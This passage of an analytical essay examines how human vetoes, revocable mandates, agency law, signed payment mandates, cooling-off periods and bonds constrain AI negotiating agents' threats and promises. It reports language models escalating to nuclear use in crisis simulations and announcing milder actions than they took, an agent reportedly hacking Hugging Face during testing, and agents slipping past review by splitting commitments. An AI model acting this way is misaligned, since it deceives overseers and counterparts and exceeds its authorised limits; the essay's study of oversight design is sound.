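| Execution veto | An act that the agent has committed to | Down, for threats and promises alike |

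### Approving a commitment before the agent makes it

A commitment veto mainly delays the agent's commitment. Once the manager approves the demand for 70, it binds the agent as firmly as it would have without a veto. Until then the agent stays flexible, and the manager may learn that firm B's agent has already committed. She should then veto the demand, since getting 30 is better than getting nothing.

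If both firms have this veto, the delay prevents most accidental clashes. Suppose each manager takes anywhere from zero to sixty minutes to approve a commitment, and news of it takes one minute to reach the other firm. Even if both agents ask at the same moment, the two approvals fall within a minute of each other only about 3 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the slower manager hears the news in time and withholds approval.

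However, the manager who approves faster gets 70 for her firm. Each firm therefore gains by approving more quickly than the other, and the quickest way to approve is without thinking. A firm with no commitment veto is even faster. The veto does the most good when both firms have it, but neither firm can arrange that alone.

### When the right to reject a deal helps the principal

Schelling's representative could hold out for $16,000 because his board had authorised no more and could not meet. Political scientists generalise this as the Schelling conjecture, which holds that a negotiator who needs someone at home to approve a deal gets better terms abroad. Koenig and Slapin (2004) describe it as a paradox of strength through weakness, in which a state gains power by claiming that isolationist politicians at home limit what it can agree to.

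In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as two-level games. A leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home who must ratify the result. An agreement has to be acceptable to the ratifiers on both sides. The side whose ratifiers are harder to satisfy gets better terms, but if they are too hard to satisfy, no acceptable deal remains. If firm B knows that firm A's manager rejects anything under 60, and firm B's manager would accept 40, firm A gets 60. If both managers reject anything under 60, the talks fail, just as they do when both agents commit to 70.

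Usually the counterpart has to guess how picky the ratifier is. Suppose firm B's agent can make one offer for dividing the 100. It believes that firm A's manager will reject anything under 60 with probability 0.3, and will otherwise accept 20. Two offers are worth considering:

- If it offers 60, the manager always accepts and firm B keeps 40.
- If it offers 20, the manager accepts 70 per cent of the time and firm B then keeps 80, so it expects 56.

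Firm B's agent does best by offering 20, and the talks fail 30 per cent of the time. Firm A expects 14, less than the 20 it would get by sending an agent that everyone knows will accept 20. Bystanders expect to lose 15 if failed talks cost them 50, as in the earlier example.

Talks would never fail if firm B's agent knew the threshold. It would offer 60 to a strict manager and 20 to a lenient one, and on average firm A would get 32 and firm B 68. Firm A can't solve the problem just by announcing the threshold, because a lenient manager would also claim to be strict.

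A lower threshold would serve firm A much better. If the strict manager insists on h, firm B's agent offers h only when the chance of meeting her is above (h − 20)/80. That cutoff is 0.5 for h = 60 but only 0.25 for h = 40. When the chance is 0.3, firm B's agent therefore offers 40, the talks always succeed, and firm A always gets 40, nearly three times what it would get on average if the strict manager insisted on 60.

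Formal work on the conjecture also finds that the effect of a veto depends on what each side knows. Most early models let only one side face a ratifier. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) lets both sides face one. If one negotiator's constraint is tight and the other's is loose or moderate, the first does better than if neither had a constraint, and the second does worse. With incomplete information, the opposite of Schelling's prediction can occur. Firm A's fall from 20 to 14 illustrates how a veto can backfire when the other side has to guess.

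Humphreys is more favourable to the conjecture. In his model the ratifiers act strategically, and ratification then consistently helps negotiators, even in settings where earlier models found no effect. A negotiator gains when the ratifiers on its side are divided over the issues that divide the two negotiators. By that reasoning, a divided board might get firm A a better price than a single manager would.

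A reputation for toughness can also hurt the side that has it. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models leaders who bargain abroad while voters at home decide whether to keep them in office. If voters choose based on what they expect each candidate to do next, hawks may turn down deals that would benefit both sides. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse deals than doves do.

Evidence from real negotiations gives the conjecture some support. Meunier argues that the European Union often succeeds in trade talks with the United States because its institutions give its negotiators bargaining power. Hug and Koenig (2002) studied the talks that led to the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty, which all fifteen member states had to ratify. The talks began from a deliberately broad draft, and the member states removed about half of its issues to reach agreement. Hug and Koenig find that domestic ratification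 hurdles help explain which issues remained, so a veto can reduce the number of issues a deal covers as well as change its terms.

For an AI agent, the conjecture applies only if the person who ratifies the deal is harder to please than the agent and firm B can tell. Many reviewers will meet neither condition. A manager who would accept 20 rather than no deal gives firm A no leverage, even if she has a formal right to refuse. She may still catch the agent's mistakes, which is a good reason to have her review deals, but her veto gives firm B no reason to offer more.

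### Stopping a threat before the agent carries it out

An execution veto weakens threats because it makes the counterpart doubt they will be carried out. Suppose firm A's agent threatens to do 100 of damage unless firm B pays 30. If firm B thinks the agent will carry out the threat with probability p, its expected loss from refusing is 100p, so it pays only if p is above 0.3. If a manager at firm A has to approve the damage, and doing it would also hurt firm A, firm B might put p at 0.1. Its expected loss from refusing is then 10, which is less than 30, so it refuses, and firm A has little reason to make the threat.

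In general, the threat works when p is greater than the demand divided by the damage. A manager who stops nineteen threats out of twenty defeats this threat, since firm B's expected loss is 5. But if the agent threatens damage of 1,000, the expected loss is 50 and firm B pays. An execution veto therefore needs a cap on how much harm the agent can threaten. Without one, firm A can make up for the manager's reluctance by threatening more damage, and the rare threat she lets through will do far more harm.

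The same veto also weakens promises, often more than it weakens threats. Suppose firm B must spend 30 now in return for a promised payment of 50. It will do so only if the chance of payment is above 0.6. If a manager lets half of all commitments go ahead, the harmful threat of 100 still works but the useful promise of 50 fails. A better design would let the manager stop acts that harm the counterpart but not payments she has already ratified.

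An execution veto lets the manager abandon the firm demand for 70 and settle for less. That makes the demand an uncertain commitment of the kind Crawford modelled. If each side's manager steps in half the time, 25 per cent of talks still end in deadlock.

All this assumes that people usually refrain from costly acts of punishment. The ultimatum game tests that assumption. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money would accept 10 out of 100, because rejecting it means giving up 10 to deprive the other player of 90. Yet people typically refuse very unequal offers, as the Effective Altruism Foundation notes, citing experiments going back to 1982. The Foundation equates such a refusal with carrying out a threat in a one-off encounter, and concludes that systems with a human in the loop may still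 carry out threats that a purely self-interested player would drop.

The threat can work even if the manager is not very vengeful. If firm B expects her to approve the damage one time in three, its expected loss is 33, so it pays the 30. However, the experiments may overstate the danger for an execution veto. The player who rejects 10 is punishing someone for a mean offer, while a manager at firm A would be punishing firm B for resisting extortion, so she should be less indignant. She would probably be angrier if the agent had threatened firm B for breaking a contract, and the ultimatum game seems a closer guide to that case.

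The experiments also apply to ratification, because a manager who turns down 20 out of anger acts like the strict manager in the earlier example. Her spite makes her threat to refuse more credible, which can win firm A a better offer, but it also makes the talks more likely to fail.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear command is the hardest case for an execution veto, because a state may want its enemies to believe that nothing could stop it from retaliating. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no formal veto, but he effectively exercised one by judging the warning to be a computer error and not passing it to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had passed it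 on.

The Soviet Union's retaliation system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, worked as follows once someone had switched it on:

1. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too.
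4. It then passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Even Dead Hand left the last decision to a person, although someone in a sealed bunker with no working telephone line would have had few ways to detect a false alarm. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own automated response system because newer weapons leave leaders less time to react.

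*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have publicly said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges cover only the decision itself, so they would not stop an AI system from shaping the intelligence and options that a leader sees.

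A state that keeps a human in control would lose some leverage if automated threats are more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, Vladimir Putin's warning was vague. In another, he explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon. In a third, he also announced that an AI system would carry out the nuclear strike automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack, and Western intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on.

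In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the explicit threat was automated. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when it was not. The automated version stated outright that a computer would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped this sentence. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line.

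In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the milder wording to 117 members of parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

| Average answer from members of parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat | Explicit and automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
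| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely affected whether these politicians believed the threat, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down.

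These results weaken the case for automation, since the people closest to power found an ordinary explicit threat about as believable as an automated one. They also show that an execution veto may do little to defuse a threat. Without automation, members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at nearly 40 per cent. That is above the 30 per cent needed in the example of firm A's threat, and the harm from nuclear war would be far more than three times the harm of giving in to most threats. However, the survey was a paper exercise, and a real government would have to work out for itself whether the machine was on.

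### Language models in simulated crises

How often a human would need to use a veto depends on what the agent proposes. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early crisis simulation in which five language models played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models tended to escalate suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict it.

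*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and notified only that player.

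| Share of games in which the model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose its one full nuclear war, whereas GPT-5.2's two happened because the accident rule escalated its chosen actions, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. A person with an execution veto might have prevented those escalations if the accident was a software fault and not a misunderstanding at a later stage. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen to bring both games close to disaster, so a veto that covered only the final launch would have come very late.

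GPT-5.2 also shows why a company can't use an agent's behaviour in calm conditions to decide how much oversight the agent needs. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent reduced its own aggression after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The models never used any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. If a counterpart behaves like this, it does not follow the calculation in which firm B pays once p exceeds 0.3. The threat then gains nothing, and firm A must either retreat or do the damage. That is a strong reason to give a human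 a veto over making the threat as well as carrying it out.

Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation. The team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2.

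In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them between 8 and 22 per cent of the time. They were much less escalatory than the models in Payne's study, probably in part because each question stood alone and no rival was escalating in return. But both studies found that models threaten nuclear use much more readily than they start a full nuclear war.

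The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. An official who asks such a model once may see it recommend a nuclear threat that it would not recommend if she asked again. Showing her several runs would at least reveal the disagreement.

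Neither study compared the models with human experts facing the same choices, and neither let a human veto a model's choices. The results suggest that a person with a veto would often have reason to use it, but they are not evidence that she would.

### How a veto can fail

A person can hold a veto and still have little control. Suppose firm A's agent closes 400 contracts a day and a manager must ratify each one. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds per contract. If one contract in a thousand contains a dangerous commitment, she sees one every two and a half days on average. Because she approves hundreds of harmless contracts in between, she will probably soon be approving them by habit.

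Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, gives another reason to expect this. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position may simply believe the machine. Petrov's scepticism saved the situation in 1983, but an officer who had seen the system give a thousand correct readings might have found it harder to doubt the next one.

Firm A could ask the manager to review only large or irreversible commitments. If these are 2 per cent of the total, she sees eight a day and has an hour for each. But if the agent sorts the contracts, it decides which ones she sees. An agent could also split one large commitment into many small ones that each fall below the review threshold, perhaps without intending to deceive. So the threshold would have to apply to the agent's total exposure to a counterpart, not to single contracts.

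Some decisions leave no time for review. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, before it recovered. A person who had to approve each trade could not have kept up. A manager can control fast agents only by setting limits beforehand, which is closer to a revocable mandate than to a veto.

More time does not help a reviewer who cannot judge what she is approving. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk on AI governance, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the system's advice most often when it would help them most. He concludes that decision makers who know this about themselves should bind themselves in advance to defer to the AI.

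Automation bias makes people trust a system too much, while Himmelreich's problem makes them trust it too little. Both could affect the same manager, who might approve routine contracts without scrutiny and overrule the agent on the hard ones. Himmelreich's remedy depends on the AI's advice being better than the human's judgement, so it suits diagnosis or forecasting better than threats. In Payne's games the models never made a concession, so a leader who had promised to defer to them could not have made one either.

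A reviewer may also depend on the agent's description of its proposal. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described its expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Claude's public announcements were accurate when little was at stake, but at the middle and higher levels of escalation, about 60 to 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Those announcements were meant for an opponent, and the models may be more candid with an overseer. Even so, a manager should approve the action itself rather than the agent's summary of it, and the software should then enforce what the manager approved.

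The information can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. People were in charge throughout, but the program's operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces moved to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

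An agent that wants to follow its principal's wishes would avoid some of these problems, because it would consult the principal before doing anything drastic. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, argues that such good intentions are not enough to prevent conflicts that the principal would not endorse. It lists three possible causes: agents may fail to consult their overseers, lack the skills to cooperate, or misunderstand what their principals want from cooperation. An agent can only ask about a decision that it recognises as important. Even a loyal agent won't bring a clause to firm A's manager if it mistakes the clause for standard wording.

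Sometimes nobody is available to approve or veto a commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the extreme example of a war between AI systems that has killed everyone who could give approval, which matters for surrogate goals in particular. More ordinary causes include a sleeping manager or a cut cable. Designers therefore have to decide what the agent does by default when it gets no answer. If it goes ahead unless someone objects, an attacker who wants a threat carried out has a reason to cut the cable, since that removes the veto. If it stops unless someone approves, firm B may deliver its goods and never be paid because a manager was on holiday. The safer default is to stop when the commitment is a threat, and to pay when a manager has already ratified the payment.

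## Mandates that can be revoked

A veto only works if someone is available to use it. With a revocable mandate, firm A sets limits in advance, lets its agent act alone within them, and keeps the right to withdraw the agent's authority. *Prospective revocation* ends that authority from that point on but leaves existing deals in force. *Retrospective revocation* undoes commitments the agent has already made.

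Suppose firm A's agent signs a deal with firm B for 50 on Monday, and firm A withdraws the agent's authority on Tuesday. If the revocation applies only to future deals, firm A still has to carry out this one, so firm B can rely on it. If firm A can also undo the deal, firm B can't rely on it until that right expires.

A demand for 70 usually works differently, because it often exists only as an instruction to the agent. In that case, Firm A can replace the agent with one that accepts less. Prospective revocation is enough to weaken the demand without weakening the deal for 50.

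| What firm A's agent has done | If firm A can only withdraw authority | If firm A can also undo commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a deal for 50 | The deal stands | Firm B can't rely on the deal |
| Announced that it will accept no less than 70 | A new agent can accept less | A new agent can accept less |
| Threatened damage that it would have to do itself | Firm A can stop the damage | Firm A can stop the damage |
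| Signed a smart contract that fines firm A for accepting less than 70 | The fine stands | Firm A can cancel the fine |

The smart contract in the last row shows the limit of prospective revocation. An agent that can write its demand into a contract with a third party can keep the demand in force after its own authority ends. A right to undo everything the agent has done would solve this, but it would also destroy useful promises. Like an execution veto, it may even harm promises more than threats.

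### What agency law does when authority ends

Courts have long had to deal with human agents who lose their authority. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, which gives an agent "power to affect the principal's legal relations", subject to the principal's right of control. An agent can have this power in two main ways:

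- *Actual authority* covers what the agent reasonably believes its principal wants it to do, based on what the principal has said or done.
- *Apparent authority* covers what the counterpart reasonably believes the agent may do, based on what the principal has said or done.

Revocation ends actual authority when the agent learns of it. Apparent authority can last longer, until the counterpart no longer has good reason to believe the agent is authorized. Suppose a human buyer has ordered steel from firm B for years on firm A's behalf. Firm A dismisses him in the morning without telling firm B, and he places another order that afternoon. Firm A has to pay for the steel, though it can try to recover the money from him. If firm A had told firm B, the order would not have bound firm A. The loss therefore tends to fall on the side that could most easily have prevented it.

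These rules stop a principal from escaping a promise by secretly revoking its agent's authority. They don't give threats the same protection, because the target of a threat doesn't want to hold firm A to it. Agency law thus keeps promises reliable while leaving firm A free to abandon its threats, which is roughly what a designer of AI agents would want.

A principal can normally dismiss an agent even after promising not to, although it may then owe damages. The main exception is a power that the principal gives as security. For example, a borrower may authorise a lender to sell some property if the loan goes unpaid, and the borrower can't cancel that power just before the sale. The power protects the lender, who would not have made the loan without it. This exception also helps principals make binding promises, but it would not let firm A make an ordinary negotiator irrevocable just to look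 tougher.

### Where software doesn't fit

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so its rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. One gap arises when an agent claims authority it doesn't have. A human agent may then owe the counterpart compensation, but software has no assets, so the loss has to fall on the principal, the counterpart or the company that supplied the agent.

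The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed part of this problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Under the Model Law, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A firm can't avoid a contract merely because its system did something unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

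OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a clear example of such a surprise, in which a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for $1. If the chatbot agreed, the customer could hardly claim that he thought the dealer had expected this. Cases are harder when the mistake is plausible. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent that sells a product for half its value, which a buyer might reasonably think is a discount. They also mention Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

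The Model Law helps determine whose contract an agent has made, but it is much less help in determining when a revocation takes effect. The timing matters more when agents act quickly. An agent that closes 400 contracts in 24 hours averages about 17 an hour, so if news of the revocation takes an hour to reach everyone it deals with, about 17 more contracts may bind its principal.

Legal scholars disagree about how much agency law can help here. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to identify problems of authority, loyalty and delegation. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, and whether it can delegate to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable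 decisions at great speed and scale.

Desai and Riedl prefer to treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and to look for solutions in software engineering. They point out that agents act largely through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request a service from another. The software approach seems more promising for revocation. If firm B's server checks the agent's credential before each deal, it will refuse the agent's next request once firm A cancels the credential. The cancellation ends the agent's authority and gives firm B notice at the same moment. Firm A would still have to cancel any credentials the agent had passed on to other agents.

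### OpenAI's rules on an agent's scope

OpenAI applies a similar idea to the agent's own behaviour. Its 2025 Model Spec requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy" covering what the agent may pursue, what time, money and data it may use, and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, and asks the user to confirm.

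Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. The agent may not exceed its limits even if that seems to be in the user's interest. The same limits apply to its sub-agents and to their sub-agents, all of which must stop when asked. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a structured form, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that other software can enforce it. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users start approving everything out of habit.

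Under these rules, revocation applies only to the agent's future actions. If the user tells the agent to stop after it has bought a flight, it must stop, but the airline still has the money. OpenAI tries to limit this problem by telling agents to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. An agent that tidies an inbox, for instance, should archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. Before an irreversible step, an agent should consider a trial run or write down how to limit the damage if someone shuts it down halfway.

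OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the new version keeps the London example and the ban on exceeding limits. It also describes an agent with standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000. The agent must stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, because the change may be a sign of fraud. Firm A could use the same design to suspend an agent's authority when the facts behind its mandate change, even if the firm hasn't noticed the change.

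The new version also tells agents not to get around a restriction by delegating, and to support attempts to correct them or shut them down. But Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that control of side effects is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. In the 2025 version, it was a root rule that no user could change. A firm may therefore find it easier to authorize its agent to take irreversible steps.

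A written scope also doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's models don't yet fully follow the spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the October update to OpenAI's guidelines followed the company's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. For large commitments, some system outside the agent should check that the agent stays within its limits.

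### Signed mandates for payments

Payment systems can do some of this checking. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. In the first version of the specification, a user who is present signs a *cart mandate* for particular goods at a particular price, after the merchant signs the same offer. A user who will be away signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. This mandate describes in ordinary language what the agent may buy and has an expiry time. It can also restrict the agent to certain merchants or products and require that purchases be refundable. A separate *payment mandate* signals to the payment network that an AI agent was involved.

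In OpenAI's scheme, the agent is supposed to stop when its time runs out. With a signed mandate, the merchant can check that the authority has expired and refuse the sale, even if the agent is faulty or an attacker has taken it over. The signature also helps settle disputes about who authorised a purchase.

If a user changes her mind an hour after signing a mandate, the merchant can't learn this from the expiry time. To find out, the merchant or the payment network would need to check a current list of cancelled mandates before each sale. People could also disagree about whether a purchase fits the ordinary-language description. The refund requirement is a small form of retrospective revocation, and a merchant who dislikes it can decline the sale or charge more.

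Google's design limits what an agent can promise to pay for purchases, but an agent could still threaten to publish a rival's secrets without using a payment network.

### Whether instructions still bind if the principal can change them

One of Schelling's ways to commit is to send an agent with strict instructions. The commitment may fail if the principal can secretly replace the instructions, and economists have worked out when this happens.

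Suppose an outside vendor runs firm A's agent. Firm A and the vendor publish a contract under which the vendor owes firm A 60 if the agent accepts less than 70. Firm B can reason as follows:

1. If firm B insists on an even split and the agent refuses, firm A and the vendor have nothing to share.
2. If the agent accepts, they have 50 to share.
3. The penalty of 60 only moves money between the two of them, so it doesn't change what they have in total.
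4. They can therefore tear up the contract in private and both gain. The vendor might take 10 and firm A 40.
5. Since they will do this once firm B holds out, firm B has no reason to accept 30.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) studies contracts that outsiders can't see. In the simplest case, such a contract commits the principal to nothing. The other party can't react to terms it doesn't observe, so the principal might as well give the agent whatever instructions suit the principal best. The result changes if the agent has its own interests, because the terms needed to manage the agent may also affect how it bargains.

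Mathias Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) showed that private information can also keep a published contract in force. Suppose backing down would damage the vendor's reputation with its other clients. This would cost the vendor either 10 or 45, with equal probability, and only the vendor knows which. Firm A has time for one offer before the deadline. An offer of 45 always succeeds but leaves firm A with 5 of the 50. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time and leaves firm A with 40 when it does, so it is worth 20 on average. Firm A therefore offers 10, and half the time the demand for 70 stands.

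Firm B can then expect only 25 from holding out for half, so it accepts 30. The contract gives firm A an advantage even though its two parties are free to change it, because they might not agree on the change.

Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard extended this work to competing pairs of principals and agents in *Competing Vertical Structures* (1995). In their model, each pair publishes a contract and can then secretly renegotiate it. The published contract still matters because it determines what the agent gets if it rejects the new terms. When the agent will also have private information, those fallback terms can affect the secret deal and so the behaviour that rivals expect. The size of this effect depends on how the pairs compete.

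An AI agent that firm A runs itself has neither of these sources of commitment. Firm A can change the agent's instructions without its consent, and the agent has no fallback payment to defend. OpenAI's rule on conflicting instructions makes the change even easier, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one with the same level of authority. In an example from the 2026 version of the Model Spec, a user asks the agent to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate cake, the agent checks with him and orders it if he confirms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this.

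The weakness of such instructions is useful in bargaining because firm A can't make a demand for 70 credible just by typing it into its agent's instructions. It could type something else a minute later. But OpenAI ranks the instructions of a developer, who builds a product on its models, above those of the product's user. If the vendor is the developer and sets the minimum of 70, firm A can't remove it by instructing the agent. It has to negotiate with the vendor, and Dewatripont's argument applies again. A rule that makes mandates revocable should therefore let the principal revoke them without anyone else's agreement. Whether firm B can see the current instructions is a separate question of transparency.

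### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period lets a principal revoke a commitment for a limited time after the agent makes it. If the two firms' agents both commit to 70, either side can still withdraw before the demands become final. But if both periods end at the same moment, clashes are as common as they would be without a cooling-off period.

Once both agents have committed, each chooses whether to hold or withdraw, and the payoffs are the same as in the original game. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore holds with probability 0.4 and has an expected payoff of 42. Withdrawing early doesn't help, because the other side would see it and hold.

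The cooling-off period also makes the first commitment much safer. Committing against a committed rival is now worth 42 instead of 0, more than the 30 from staying flexible. Committing against a flexible rival is still worth 70, compared with 50 from staying flexible. Both agents therefore always commit at first, and 16 per cent of negotiations still fail.

The outcome changes if one firm's cooling-off period ends earlier. Suppose firm B can withdraw until noon and firm A until one o'clock. If firm B hasn't withdrawn by noon, it no longer can. Firm A must then choose between 30 and nothing, so it withdraws. The firm that loses its right to withdraw first gets 70, so each firm wants a shorter cooling-off period than its rival. Without a common rule, the firms would race to give up the right to withdraw instead of racing to commit.

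A court or trading platform could avoid this race by tossing a coin to decide whose period ends first.

| Cooling-off rule | Chance of a clash | Each firm expects | Bystanders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42 | −8 |
| Both periods end together | 16% | 42 | −8 |
| A coin toss decides whose period ends first | 0% | 50 | 0 |

The coin toss works only if the firm with more time learns what the other has done before its own period ends. It also assumes that this firm will accept 30 rather than get nothing. If agents can choose their demands freely, they may ask for 95 in case they win the toss, and a manager left with 5 may refuse out of anger. A cap on demands would make the rule safer.

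Cooling-off periods also make ordinary deals slower and more expensive. If firm B has to spend 30 to prepare a delivery, it will wait until firm A can no longer withdraw. The right to withdraw can also give the buyer a free bet on prices. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 50 for goods whose market price tomorrow is equally likely to be 40 or 60. If the price rises, the buyer keeps the deal. If it falls, the buyer withdraws and buys elsewhere for 40. This costs the seller 5 on average compared with a binding deal, so the seller will want about 5 up front. For small, routine purchases, the delay and the fee may do more harm than the clashes they are meant to prevent.

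### Spending caps, expiry dates and bonds

A principal can also make its agent's commitments partly revocable, or limit the damage they can do while they are in force. A spending cap of $4,000 limits what a principal can lose through its agent's promises, if the agent's sub-agents share the same $4,000. The cap does little about demands or threats, because an agent can insist on 70 without spending anything.

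An expiry date does more to weaken a demand. Suppose the 100 available to the firms shrinks by 10 per cent each day they fail to agree, and firm A's agent has committed to demanding 70 for four days. If firm B waits for the demand to lapse and the firms then split what is left equally, each gets about 33. Firm B prefers this to the 30 on offer now, so firm A would do better to stay flexible and take 50 at once. If the demand lasted five days, firm B would get slightly less than 30 by waiting and would give in. The right expiry date therefore depends on how quickly the available gain shrinks, and a demand that expires only after the last chance to agree has the same effect as a permanent one.

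Mandates that expire can also create commitment power. If firm A's agent loses its authority an hour before the deadline and nobody is there to renew it, the agent's last offer becomes final. Firm A could arrange this on purpose, as Schelling's buyer could with a board that doesn't meet for months. Someone with authority to make concessions should be available when the agent's mandate ends.

With a bond, firm A deposits money that it loses if it revokes its agent's mandate. A bond of the right size can make a promise credible without making an aggressive demand credible. Suppose firm B has to spend 30 in return for a promised payment of 50. If firm A deposits 30, which goes to firm B if firm A revokes the mandate, firm B can't lose by going ahead. Now suppose firm A instead deposits 30 that it loses if it accepts less than 70 from a negotiation. Firm B can safely hold out for half, because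 firm A would rather drop the demand and take 50 than get nothing, unless dropping it costs more than 50.

In this example, limiting bonds to 40 would preserve the promise but weaken the demand. Firm A might try to get around the limit by posting a larger bond with someone else, but it would gain nothing unless it showed that bond to firm B.

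## Banning conditional threats in model specifications

Unlike vetoes and revocable mandates, which weaken an agent's promises along with its threats, a ban on conditional threats would leave its promises intact. A developer could put the ban in its model specification, and it would then apply to the developer's models whichever principal they act for. But the models would have to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining pressure, and philosophers and lawyers have disagreed for decades about how to do that.

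### Worse off than what?

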